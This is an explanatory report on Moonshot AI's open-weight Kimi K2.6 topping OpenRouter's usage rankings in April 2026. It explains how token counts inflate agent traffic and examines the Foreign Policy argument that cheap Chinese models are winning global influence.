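# Kimi K2.6 at the top of OpenRouter and the debate over China's open-model strategy

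## Kimi K2.6, open-weight models and OpenRouter

Kimi K2.6 is a large language model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026. Before the end of the month, it became the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of AI models. On 7 May, the policy analyst Agathe Demarais argued in Foreign Policy magazine that cheap, good-enough Chinese models were spreading worldwide while the West focused on the most powerful closed systems. In her account, low prices and free downloads lead people to use the models and then depend on them, and that dependence brings influence. Each of these steps is open to dispute, and so is how much a ranking on one marketplace can show.

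### Tokens, APIs and agents

A large language model consists almost entirely of numbers, called weights or parameters, which store most of what it has learned. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm turns during training until the model can predict text and then produce it.

The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Companies measure and bill usage by the token, and they usually charge less for input tokens, which the model reads, than for output tokens, which it writes. For K2.6, Moonshot charged $0.95 per million input tokens and $4.00 per million output tokens.

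The public mostly uses these models through a chat window. Developers use an API, an interface through which their own program sends text to the model and gets an answer back. Increasingly, that program is an agent, which has the model work through a task in many steps, such as running code or searching the web. Agents use many tokens because the model rereads its earlier work before each new step. Moonshot AI's release post, *Kimi K2.6*, describes a run in which the model spent 13 hours speeding up an eight-year-old piece of financial trading software, calling tools more than 1,000 times and changing over 4,000 lines of code.

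### Closed, open-weight and open-source

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers. Customers can use these closed models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, only through services that the developer permits. Moonshot released K2.6 as an open-weight model by posting its weights on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models. Anyone with enough hardware can download K2.6, run it privately and alter it, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies.

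Open-weight models can also have any number of providers, companies that run a model on their own servers and charge for access, whereas a closed model has only those its developer allows. On the day K2.6 was released, four outside firms (Novita, Baseten, Fireworks and Parasail) already offered it alongside Moonshot. An American business can therefore use a Chinese model without sending any text to a Chinese company.

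An open-source model should also come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how it was made, although researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much of the training a developer must disclose. K2.6 does not meet any strict definition because Moonshot has not disclosed its training data or methods, as the newsletter The Batch noted in *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine. Moonshot nonetheless refers to "open sourcing" K2.6 in its release post, and "open source" and "open weight" are used interchangeably in much of the press and the policy debate.

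The licence is still generous. The standard MIT licence, which programmers have used for decades, lets anyone use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot released K2.6 under a Modified MIT License with one added condition. Makers of commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model in the family worded this as a requirement to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 on the product's interface. These companies owe Moonshot no money, and nor do providers that sell K2.6 in direct competition with Moonshot's own service.

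### What Moonshot built

When Moonshot released K2.6, it was a small company compared with its American rivals. CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) put the company's annual recurring revenue at just over $100 million and its latest valuation at $18 billion. Moonshot had released the first Kimi K2 in July 2025 and updated the family every few months since, most recently with K2.5 in January 2026. K2.6 kept the architecture of K2.5, so providers already running K2.5 could deploy K2.6 in the same way.

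Moonshot AI's model card, the technical description published with the weights, lists 1 trillion total parameters for K2.6, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Only some are active because the model uses a design called mixture of experts. Nearly every layer has 384 separate blocks, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token, along with one shared expert that processes every token. Because only about 3% of the parameters are used for each token, the model costs far less to run than its full size would suggest.

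Using only some experts for each token saves computation but not memory, because a provider must keep all the experts loaded in case the next token needs them. Moonshot stores each weight in four bits, but a trillion weights still take up about half a terabyte. Dell's version of the model card lists a handful of data-centre servers with Nvidia or AMD accelerators as suitable hardware. Anyone can download K2.6, but most individuals and small firms will still rent it from a provider.

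The model accepts text, images and video and answers in text. Its context window, the amount it can process at once, is 262,144 tokens, or about 200,000 English words. Moonshot built it for agent work. In what the company calls an agent swarm, K2.6 splits a job into parts and hands them to up to 300 copies working in parallel, across up to 4,000 steps; the limits for K2.5 were 100 copies and 1,500 steps. Moonshot also reports that its engineers left a K2.6 agent running for five days without a break to monitor systems and respond to faults.

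### Where K2.6 stood in April 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines results from a set of benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index. On release day, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) gave the model 54 points, more than any other open-weight model, while the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each had 57. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that by 30 April the open-weight MiMo V2.5 Pro, from the Chinese electronics maker Xiaomi, had also scored 54, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had raised the highest score of any available model to 60. The six-point gap was still smaller than a year earlier, when the best open-weight model scored 22 and the best closed model 35.

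Such an average conceals how much the gap varies by task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the three leading open-weight models scored between 34% and 36%, against 44% for GPT-5.5. On research-level physics problems they scored 4% to 12%, against GPT-5.5's 27%. The gap was much smaller in ordinary programming. Code Arena ranks models by having people compare two pieces of web-development work without knowing which model made which. On 26 April it placed K2.6 sixth of 67, with 1,529 points against 1,565 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

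Moonshot's own results are more flattering. They put K2.6 at 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 57.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.4%. But Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5 came out before the month ended. Together, these numbers suggest that K2.6 was close to the frontier in coding and routine office tasks, and clearly behind it in the most difficult reasoning.

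The April scores cannot be compared with later ones because Artificial Analysis keeps revising its index. K2.6 scored 44 on the version in use in July. Doubleword, one of the model's providers, lists a score of 27 on version 4.3 on its page *Kimi K2.6*, although the model had not changed.

K2.6 is also no longer Moonshot's best model. In July 2026 the company introduced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, a context window of a million tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third overall on the July version of the index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI and 13 points above K2.6. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July under stricter terms. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes a new clause for businesses that sell access to models as a service. If such a business and its affiliates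 take in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison also observed that Moonshot now consistently calls its model "open weight" and not "open source". Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot introduced a further version, K3.1 Pro, in October and promised to release its weights on 4 November.

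### What OpenRouter does

OpenRouter, which started in early 2023, lets developers use models from many companies through one account, with one bill and one way of sending requests. Developers would ordinarily need a separate account for each company, with its own bill and a slightly different request format. To use OpenRouter, a developer opens an account, buys credits in advance and receives a key that identifies their program to OpenRouter's API. Each request contains text and the name of a model. Because the API follows OpenAI's format, which most programming tools already support, switching from GPT to Kimi can be as simple as changing the model name.

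OpenRouter passes each request to a provider, which runs the model, and then returns the answer to the developer. OpenRouter's page for K2.6, *MoonshotAI* (2026), lists 20 providers, including the Chinese firm Baidu and the American firms CoreWeave and Crusoe. The developer can let OpenRouter balance price against speed, tell it to favour the fastest provider or the one most accurate at calling tools, or exclude particular providers. If a provider returns an error, OpenRouter automatically sends the request to the next one. Over one 24-hour period, this raised the share of K2.6 requests that succeeded from 94.48% to 99.91%.

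The providers all start from the same weights, but their services differ. The fastest on that page produced 227 tokens a second and the slowest produced eight. Accuracy varied less. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the five providers with displayed scores ranged from 85.7% to 89.0%, with Moonshot's own service at 86.6%.

When the answer is complete, OpenRouter receives the token count, works out the cost and deducts it from the developer's credits. It logs the time, the model and the number of tokens, but by default does not keep the text of requests or answers.

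OpenRouter adds no markup to providers' prices and earns its money from a fee on credit purchases. OpenRouter's *Simplifying our platform fee* (2025) set the fee at 5.5%, with a minimum of 80 cents, so $100 of credits costs $105.50. Customers on its Business plan pay 8%, according to OpenRouter's *Pricing*. Those who have their own contract with a provider can send requests through OpenRouter under that contract, free for the first $25,000 of use each month and for a 5% fee beyond that. Because the fee depends on how much customers spend rather than how many tokens they use, OpenRouter earns half as much from a developer who halves their bill by switching to a cheaper model. The company therefore has no obvious financial reason to steer users towards cheap Chinese models.

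OpenRouter has grown quickly. By August 2026 it was handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day from over 400 models, and it described its community as more than 10 million developers and companies. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, an outside estimate, put annualised revenue at $140 million in July. If all of that came from the 5.5% fee, customers were spending at a rate of roughly $2.5 billion a year through the platform. In August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $7 billion, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026). Investors had reportedly valued it at $1.3 billion only months earlier. Stripe announced on 10 November that it had completed the purchase.

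Agents account for much of K2.6's traffic on OpenRouter. The four largest public applications that OpenRouter lists for the model are all agents. A coding agent called pi is first, with 53.2 billion tokens. Claude Code is second, with 39.7 billion. Anthropic built this programming tool for its own closed models, but some users now run it with K2.6.

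## How OpenRouter counts usage and how Kimi K2.6 came first

### What goes into the count

OpenRouter ranks models by the number of tokens they process. OpenRouter's *Data API*, the documentation for a service that lets account holders download the ranking data, defines a model's total as its prompt tokens (input) plus its completion tokens (output). Both kinds count equally, so a developer who sends in a 100,000-token contract and asks for a one-word answer adds about as much to the model's total as one who has it write a novel of that length.

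OpenRouter totals tokens by day in Coordinated Universal Time, and its weekly ranking covers the seven most recent complete days. The week in which K2.6 came first therefore ran from 22 to 28 April. On its public *LLM Rankings* page, OpenRouter warns that token volume does not measure requests, users or spending, and that a high rank indicates adoption, not quality.

Each model developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and OpenRouter uses the token counts that providers report. If one tokenizer cuts a document into 1,000 tokens and another cuts it into 1,200, the second model shows 20% more usage for the same text. Counts for different companies' models are therefore not strictly comparable, as OpenRouter acknowledges in its documentation, and a small lead is weak evidence that one model was used more than another.

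OpenRouter also ranks each variant of a model separately, including free versions and dated releases. This can determine which model comes first. In the week to 6 September 2026, Tencent's Hy4 preview led with 14.7 trillion tokens, while two releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash came fourth and fifth with 12.4 trillion and 5.19 trillion. Counted together, the two releases would have come first with 17.6 trillion.

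OpenRouter's model ranking excludes private models and requests sent under zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no copy of the text. Companies with confidential material are the most likely to request this, so the ranking probably leaves out more corporate work than hobby projects. OpenRouter's separate app ranking also excludes hidden and private apps, so the agents it lists for K2.6, led by pi and Claude Code, account for an unknown share of the model's traffic.

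### Why agents dominate the count

A person chatting with a model might use a thousand tokens on a question and its answer. An agent uses far more, because each call it makes to the model resends the full record of the job so far.

Suppose the first call contains c tokens and each step adds d more. The second call then contains c + d tokens, the third c + 2d, and the last of n calls c + (n − 1)d. Added together, the calls contain

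nc + dn(n − 1)/2

prompt tokens. For a coding job that starts at 10,000 tokens, grows by 2,000 at each step and takes 50 calls, the first term is 500,000 and the second is 2.45 million, which makes 2.95 million tokens for one job. Yet the last and longest call contains only 108,000 tokens. OpenRouter counts each of those tokens 27 times on average, once for every time the model reads it. Long jobs weigh especially heavily, because the second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. A job of 100 calls would use 10.9 million tokens, nearly four times as many as a job of 50.

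Actual use of K2.6 is close to this estimate. OpenCode, a coding agent whose makers publish usage statistics, recorded 192,850 completed K2.6 sessions between 17 July and 10 September 2026, averaging 2.7 million tokens each.

Very little of this is output. On one of K2.6's first days, OpenRouter recorded 15.5 billion prompt tokens for the model, 85.5 million completion tokens and another 223 million reasoning tokens, which a model generates before it answers. Completion and reasoning tokens together made up about 2% of the total.

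When a call begins with the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse its stored results for that text and charge less for it. This is called caching. On OpenRouter, cached input for K2.6 costs about a sixth of the normal input price. In OpenCode, 91% of K2.6's input came from the cache.

Cached tokens appear to count in full toward the ranking. OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting* describes how the company itemises cached tokens for developers, but the company's definition of the ranking total does not deduct them. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It cites OpenRouter as saying that cache reads made up about 90% of the volume of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is possible only if the volume includes them. A model can therefore climb the ranking mostly on text that its providers have already processed and now sell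 at a steep discount.

At 2.95 million tokens a job, the 1.88 trillion tokens reported for K2.6's winning week would be about 640,000 jobs. About 13,000 developers could have produced all of that usage if each ran ten such jobs a day for five days.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that agent use was rising and that people used models heavily for coding and, more surprisingly, creative role-play. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reports that programming grew from 11% of OpenRouter's tokens to more than half over the course of 2025, and that agents now generate more than half of all output. It also quotes Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, who said that Chinese open-weight models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". If Clark is right, a ranking by tokens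 favours the work developers choose these models for.

### Kimi K2.6's week in first place

Kimi K2.6 handled 1.88 trillion tokens in the week to 28 April, according to reports based on OpenRouter's ranking, compared with 1.35 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.24 trillion for DeepSeek V3.2. Sonnet's total was only 9% higher than DeepSeek's, and a difference in tokenizers could easily reverse their order. K2.6's 39% lead over Sonnet is harder to explain by tokenizer differences.

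The same reports gave K2.6 a weekly growth of 7,683%. The figure is so high mostly because Moonshot released the model only on 20 April. OpenRouter compares each seven-day window with the one before it, and the earlier window, 15 to 21 April, included only the model's first two days. The later total was 77.83 times the earlier one, so the earlier window held about 24 billion tokens. OpenRouter's list of fast-growing models has a minimum of a million tokens, but it applies only to the current week, so it doesn't exclude models that had little usage the week before.

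K2.6 accounted for only a modest share of OpenRouter's traffic. The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily calculates weekly totals from OpenRouter's data, and *23.45万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续十周领跑，包揽榜单前六* (Song, 2026) continues its count into July. By this count, the platform handled 28.9 trillion tokens in the week of 18 to 24 May, after five weeks of growth, so the total in K2.6's winning week must have been lower. K2.6's share was therefore at least 6.5%, and probably less than 10%.

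Other models had processed more than twice as much only four weeks earlier. Digital Applied's *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026) put Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro at 4.65 trillion tokens a week on 1 April. Digital Applied is a marketing agency and a weak source, but its figure is consistent with those from better sources. *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026), from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), gives a platform total of 27 trillion for 30 March to 5 April, up 18.9% in a week, so the previous week's total was about 22.7 trillion. MiMo-V2-Pro's 4.65 trillion would be about 20% of that, close to the 22.3% share that Digital Applied reported for all of Xiaomi's models.

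The 4.65 trillion and the 1.88 trillion can both be right, because they are from different weeks and the leading models changed in between. In the week to 5 April, a free version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus was already first with 4.6 trillion tokens. The platform's total then fell for two weeks in a row, according to National Business Daily. Since no model had more than K2.6's 1.88 trillion in the week to 28 April, MiMo-V2-Pro must have lost at least 60% of its volume since the start of the month, and the free Qwen almost as much. At the start of April, 1.88 trillion tokens would have put K2.6 in second or third place.

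K2.6 lost first place at some point between 28 April and 17 May, less than four weeks after its release. In the week of 11 to 17 May, Tencent's Hy3 preview rose 210% and took first place, while K2.6 dropped out of the top five. National Business Daily reported this in a series that Song (2026) continues in *调用量连续八周增长！中国大模型单周包揽全球前五*. The following week DeepSeek V4 Flash came first, and K2.6 was not among the nine models on the newspaper's list. By September K2.6's use in OpenCode had fallen by 77%, to 0.1% of that agent's tokens, although Moonshot had by then replaced it with Kimi K3.

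### Free offers, new releases and the changes of leader

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, led the ranking in February with its M2.5 model, which processed 2.45 trillion tokens in a week, 197% more than the week before. Gülen attributes part of the jump to free access. The coding agent Kilo Code offered M2.5 free for a week from 12 February, and a rival, Cline, ran a similar promotion. The model kept first place in the last week of February, but its volume fell by 37%.

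Some companies release a model on OpenRouter under a code name before they announce it. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro first appeared on 11 March as Hunter Alpha, and Digital Applied reports that it was processing 500 billion tokens a day within a week, while developers guessed that it came from DeepSeek. Xiaomi revealed its name on 18 March. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus came out on a Thursday in early April and by that Saturday had set a platform record of more than 1.4 trillion tokens in one day. That was three-quarters of the weekly total that later put K2.6 in first place.

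These offers grew as the platform grew. Tencent released the full version of Hy3 on 6 July and made it free for a limited time. Hy3 led the ranking for the next two weeks, reaching 11.5 trillion tokens in the second. Song cautioned that volume during a free period is not the same as lasting use. In the week to 6 September, the standard version of Hy3 had 3.99 trillion tokens, about a third of the free version's peak, though some users had probably moved to Tencent's newer Hy4 preview.

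In August another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, which was also free, tied for first place with 11.6 trillion tokens after three days on the platform. *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (Weilai Kejijie, 2026) attributes nearly 60% of the platform's growth that week to Ox Alpha. Two weeks later the name no longer appeared in the top ten. *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (Chen, 2026) reports that in September an anonymous model called Space Bunny Alpha reached third place in less than a week with almost 14 trillion tokens. Outside testers suspected that MiniMax had made it, but neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter confirmed this.

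MiniMax openly offered a free version of M3.1 Flash in October. It entered the ranking in third place with 13.7 trillion tokens. In the week to 22 November, M3.1 Flash had 4.29 trillion tokens, up 461% on the week before, according to *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (Liu, 2026).

The consultancy Sinolytics attributes a jump of about 150% in weekly token volume to the free versions of Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. By National Business Daily's count, however, volume across OpenRouter grew by 18% in Hy3's second week at the top, so the 150% can only describe part of the traffic.

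Large growth rates can also come from new versions of existing models. DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash on 17 October, and the new version's usage rose 801% the following week to 33.6 trillion tokens, according to *环比增长801%，DeepSeek一款大模型单周调用量登顶全球第一* (Song, 2026). Usage of the version it replaced fell 45%, to 18 trillion. Based on those percentages, the two versions' combined usage rose roughly 40%, from about 36 trillion tokens to about 52 trillion. The old version's loss was equal to about half of the new version's gain.

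DeepSeek has had the longest runs at the top, and they do not fit the pattern of a brief free trial. V4 Flash, a paid but very cheap model, led for seven weeks from 18 May, and the October version of V4.1 Flash had led for five weeks by 22 November. DeepSeek had even raised the prices of its latest flagship models in August (Chu, 2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). Xiaomi also returned to first place in late July with the older MiMo-V2.5, in the week covered by East Money's *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* (2026).

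The table lists the leading model in the weeks of 2026 for which reports are at hand. When a model led for several weeks, the numbers are for the last of those weeks.

| Period | First place | Tokens (trillions) | Platform total (trillions) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid to late February | MiniMax M2.5 | 2.45 | 12.1 | Gülen |
| Late March | Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Pro | 4.65 | over 20 | Digital Applied |
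| 30 March–5 April | Alibaba Qwen3.6 Plus (free) | 4.6 | 27 | CCPIT |
| 22–28 April | Kimi K2.6 | 1.88 | under 28.9 | Reports at the time |
| 11–17 May | Tencent Hy3 preview | – | under 28.9 | Song |
| 18 May–5 July | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.34 | 46.7 | Song |
| 6–19 July | Tencent Hy3 (free) | 11.5 | 62.2 | Song |
| 20–26 July | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | – | 58 | East Money |
| 17–23 August | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 and Ox Alpha | 11.6 each | 93.4 | Weilai Kejijie |
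| 31 August–6 September | Tencent Hy4 preview | 14.7 | – | OpenRouter |
| 7–13 September | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.2 | 127 | Yicai Global |
| 21–27 September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.6 | – | Chen |
| 5–11 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41 | 172 | Chu |
| 19 October–22 November | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 65 | 210 | Liu |

The only American model that appears is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. First place also came to require far more tokens. The platform processed 7.18 trillion tokens in a week in late November 2025 and 210 trillion in a week a year later. By then, K2.6's winning total would have fallen well short of ninth place.

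### The weekly totals for China and the United States

National Business Daily and other Chinese media also add up the tokens by country. On this measure, Chinese models first passed American ones in the week of 9 to 15 February, with 4.12 trillion tokens against 2.94 trillion, according to Deep News' *China's AI Token Usage Surpasses US for the First Time*. They lost that lead but regained it in early March. In the week of 16 to 22 March they had 7.36 trillion tokens against 3.54 trillion, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Token Surge Drives Chinese AI Models' Rise* (2026). They lost the lead again in April.

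Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that the current run reached its 30th week on 22 November, with 111.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19.21 trillion for American ones. The run's first week was therefore 27 April to 3 May, so American models were still ahead by this measure in the week of 20 to 26 April, when K2.6 was on its way to the top.

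These national totals cover only the nine most-used models. Yicai Global says so for November, and earlier figures support this. For the week of 19 to 25 October, the six Chinese models that Song names add up to 93.54 trillion tokens, exactly the total the newspaper gave for China. In OpenRouter's own ranking for the week to 6 September, the seven Chinese models in the top nine add up to 56.7 trillion tokens and the two American ones to 16.5 trillion. Both sums match the totals implied by the following week's growth rates, without the 2.35 trillion tokens of MiMo-V2.5, which ranked tenth.

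The country totals therefore leave out much of the platform's traffic. In the week to 22 November, the top nine models had 130 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens, so the other 38% was not assigned to any country. That 38% is not a random sample, because American companies have many models of middling popularity on OpenRouter, and models ranked tenth or lower don't count towards their country's total, however many there are.

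The effect was large in June. In the week of 22 to 28 June, the American models on the list had 4.25 trillion of the platform's 46.7 trillion tokens, or 9%. But *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%* (Song, 2026) also cites an analysis of OpenRouter data by the research firm Exponential View, which found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had 33% of the tokens in June, down from 72% a year earlier. The nine-model list therefore showed less than a third of the American share, and it put China ahead by nearly five to one. Sacra estimates that Chinese open models had just over half of OpenRouter's usage by mid-year, which is a lead of about three to two over the three American companies' 33%.

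Counting more models also narrows the gap between Chinese and American models. For the week to 23 August, Weilai Kejijie counted 44.49 trillion tokens for the nine Chinese models in the top 20 and 19.77 trillion for the ten American ones, a ratio of 2.3 to one. Two weeks later, the ratio among the top nine alone was 3.4 to one. The difference is in the expected direction, though some of it may come from comparing different weeks rather than from the number of models counted.

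Because the list is short, the totals can also change sharply when a model enters or leaves it. In the week of 20 to 26 July, the American total fell by 68%, to 2.34 trillion tokens, and East Money reported in a headline that China led by 14.1 times. Only one American model made the list that week. The others had fallen below ninth place, so none of their volume counted toward the American total, even if their usage had barely changed.

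The same distortion can affect the Chinese total, which rose by 3.06 trillion tokens in the week of 29 June to 5 July while total usage on the platform was flat. Half of that increase came from Step 3.7 Flash, a model by the Chinese company StepFun. Its usage grew by only 2%, but it entered the list for the first time. A place had opened because an anonymous model, Owl Alpha, had left the platform. Owl Alpha turned out to be a test version of LongCat-2.0, made by the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Anonymous models also make the national count less reliable, since no one can confidently assign them to a country until their makers identify themselves.

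Shares quoted in the press may also cover only the top ten without saying so. The 61% in Gülen's headline is the Chinese share of the top ten's 8.7 trillion tokens in February. Those 5.3 trillion Chinese tokens were 44% of the 12.1 trillion on the whole platform, and any usage of Chinese models outside the top ten would raise that share. Chu repeats a figure from the broadcaster CNBC of only 6% to 13% for the same month, which must measure something different.

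By November, the Chinese lead over American models no longer depended on counting only the top-ranked models. The six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111.16 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, so the Chinese total would have been larger even if every other token had gone to an American model. The size of the lead is uncertain, and the reported ratio of almost six to one is probably well above the true ratio.

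## The Foreign Policy argument, step by step

In *How China Is Winning the Global AI Race* (2026), Agathe Demarais took Kimi K2.6's first place on OpenRouter as a sign that Western policymakers and executives could be watching the wrong race. They compare chips and ask which model is the most advanced. Meanwhile, she wrote, China was building cheap open-source models that are "good enough for most use cases". Those models might become global standards before Western governments noticed.

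Demarais is a senior policy fellow at the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, where she heads the geoeconomics and technology team. According to her ECFR profile, she previously directed global forecasting at the Economist Intelligence Unit, and before that advised the French treasury's diplomatic corps on economic policy in Russia and Lebanon. Her book *Backfire* covers the global side effects of American sanctions and export controls. She specializes in economic statecraft, and her article focuses more on influence between countries than on the models themselves.

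Chinese state media picked up the article within days. Jia (2026), in *美媒:中国正如何赢得全球人工智能竞赛*, summarised it for Chinese readers and began by reporting that Demarais believes China will win the global AI race. Demarais's headline comes close to that, but she is more careful in the text, where she writes that Chinese models "may well have become global standards" by the time the West notices.

### The five steps

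Her argument has five steps, and the definition of winning changes from one to the next. Evidence for the early steps therefore does not necessarily support the later ones.

| Step | Kind of claim | What winning means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Kimi K2.6 topped OpenRouter's ranking and was the most-used AI in the world. | Factual | Having the most use at a given moment |
| 2. Most uses need a cheap, adequate model, not the best one. | Factual, but very general | Attracting customers on price |
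| 3. Chinese firms therefore do not need the latest chips to win. | Inference | Reaching the most users without leading in capability |
| 4. Developing countries adopt Chinese models and adapt them. | Partly factual, mostly a forecast | Becoming the default in countries that have not yet chosen |
| 5. These models become standards that even better technology struggles to displace. | Forecast | Keeping users when something better exists |

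K2.6 ranked first on OpenRouter, but the ranking covers only that marketplace, so it doesn't establish whether K2.6 was the most-used AI in the world.

Demarais compares K2.6 with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to show that cheap models are adequate. According to Jia, Demarais considers the three comparable on industry benchmarks and puts K2.6's price at about $4 per million output tokens, six to eight times cheaper than the other two. That implies $24 to $32 for the American models. A company running hundreds of agents would notice the difference, though an individual hardly would.

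"Comparable" is a generous description of K2.6, which is weak in hard reasoning, but her argument only requires the model to be adequate. The price comparison is less informative than it looks, because agents process far more tokens than they generate, so their bills depend more on input prices than on output prices.

Cheap models are probably good enough for most tasks. But sorting a company's invoices and searching for flaws in a rival's software for an intelligence agency don't matter equally in a contest between states. Demarais's conclusion follows only if the ordinary tasks also bring influence.

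Demarais accepts that American export controls keep advanced processors from Chinese firms and slow their development. But she argues that those firms can win without the latest chips if Beijing's offer is universal access at low cost. Open weights strengthen her argument because outside providers can run the models on their own hardware.

Moonshot still has to train each new model, and customers expect more as the best models improve. The inference therefore holds only while Chinese companies stay fairly close to the frontier with the chips they have. That may become harder. Wang and Hung (2026), in *China's Plan for Winning the AI Race Hinges on the Token Economy*, report that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as China's in late 2025 and that, according to one analysis, the gap will reach 17 times by the second half of 2027.

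Demarais expects the contest over standards to take place mainly in developing countries, and according to Jia, she gives three reasons for thinking China has the advantage there. First, American models are too expensive for these countries to use widely. Second, American models are trained mostly on Western data and handle local contexts poorly, whereas anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and train it further on local material. Developers have already adapted a Chinese model to 20 African languages. Third, Washington treats AI as a national security race that it must win, and has little to offer countries that want useful tools at a low price.

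As evidence that this adoption has begun, she cites Alibaba's Qwen models, which accounted for more than half of the world's open-source model downloads as of March 2026. She also cites the Singapore government's announcement in November 2025 that it would build its national AI model on Qwen. Singapore's choice is striking because it could easily have afforded an American model, but that also makes it weak evidence about what poor countries will do.

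The point about local languages applies to any good open-weight model. American companies also release such models, including Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes these two as scaled-down versions of their makers' main models. China's advantage is that it releases more of its best work. An American company could reduce that advantage by doing the same.

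Demarais finally argues that Chinese models could "prove hard to displace—even by more advanced technology". Whether this is right depends largely on what she means by a standard. A model can be standard because most people currently use it, or because other products depend on it, as appliances depend on the shape of a wall socket. Only that dependence keeps a better competitor out.

K2.6's quick fall from first place shows that popularity does little to keep a single model from being replaced. Most of its successors were also Chinese, however, so Chinese models as a group may still be hard to displace. Switching would also be much harder for a government that has trained a national model on Qwen, tested it and built public services around it than for a programmer on OpenRouter. The forecast is most plausible for users in that government's position, but the ranking contains almost no information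 about them.

### Diffusion or the frontier

The idea that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it predates Chinese open-weight models. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, developed it in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, raise productivity only after firms in many industries have reorganised around them, which can take decades. In his view, the country that gains the most is the one that spreads them most widely through its own economy. This differs from a common theory that countries rise by dominating new industries and collecting the profits before rivals catch up.

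Ding supports this with history. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American industries. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where firms adopted computers more widely. Ding attributes such differences largely to education, arguing that a country needs many competent engineers to put a technology to use and that a few brilliant inventors cannot replace them.

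Demarais and Ding both doubt that having the best technology is decisive, but Ding focuses on adoption at home and Demarais on adoption abroad. In Ding's theory, a Kenyan bank that uses Qwen makes Kenya more productive, and an American firm that runs K2.6 makes the United States more productive, but neither does much for China. Demarais therefore needs another mechanism to link foreign use to Chinese influence, and she proposes dependence.

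Ding's theory gives more weight to Beijing's "AI Plus" initiative, which Brookings describes as state support for using AI in manufacturing, scientific research, education and health care. But before the current wave of open-weight models, Ding argued that China was much better at producing new technologies than at spreading them through its economy.

The opposing view is that frontier capability decides the contest. Borràs (2025), in *Open models and practical propagation*, describes a common belief in Silicon Valley that whoever leads in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans in reasoning and a broad range of skills, will gain an unmatched economic, military and social advantage. People who believe this often add that such an AI could speed up AI research, so even a short lead would grow. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the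 Biden administration focused on restricting China's access to technology because it similarly assumed that China reaching AGI first would have irreversible consequences.

A more modest version of the frontier view does not require AGI. JPMorganChase points to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that found software vulnerabilities the best human experts and other AI systems had missed. An attacker with such a model might break into a system that a defender with a slightly weaker one considers safe, so a model that is 90% as good at a tenth of the price may be a bad bargain.

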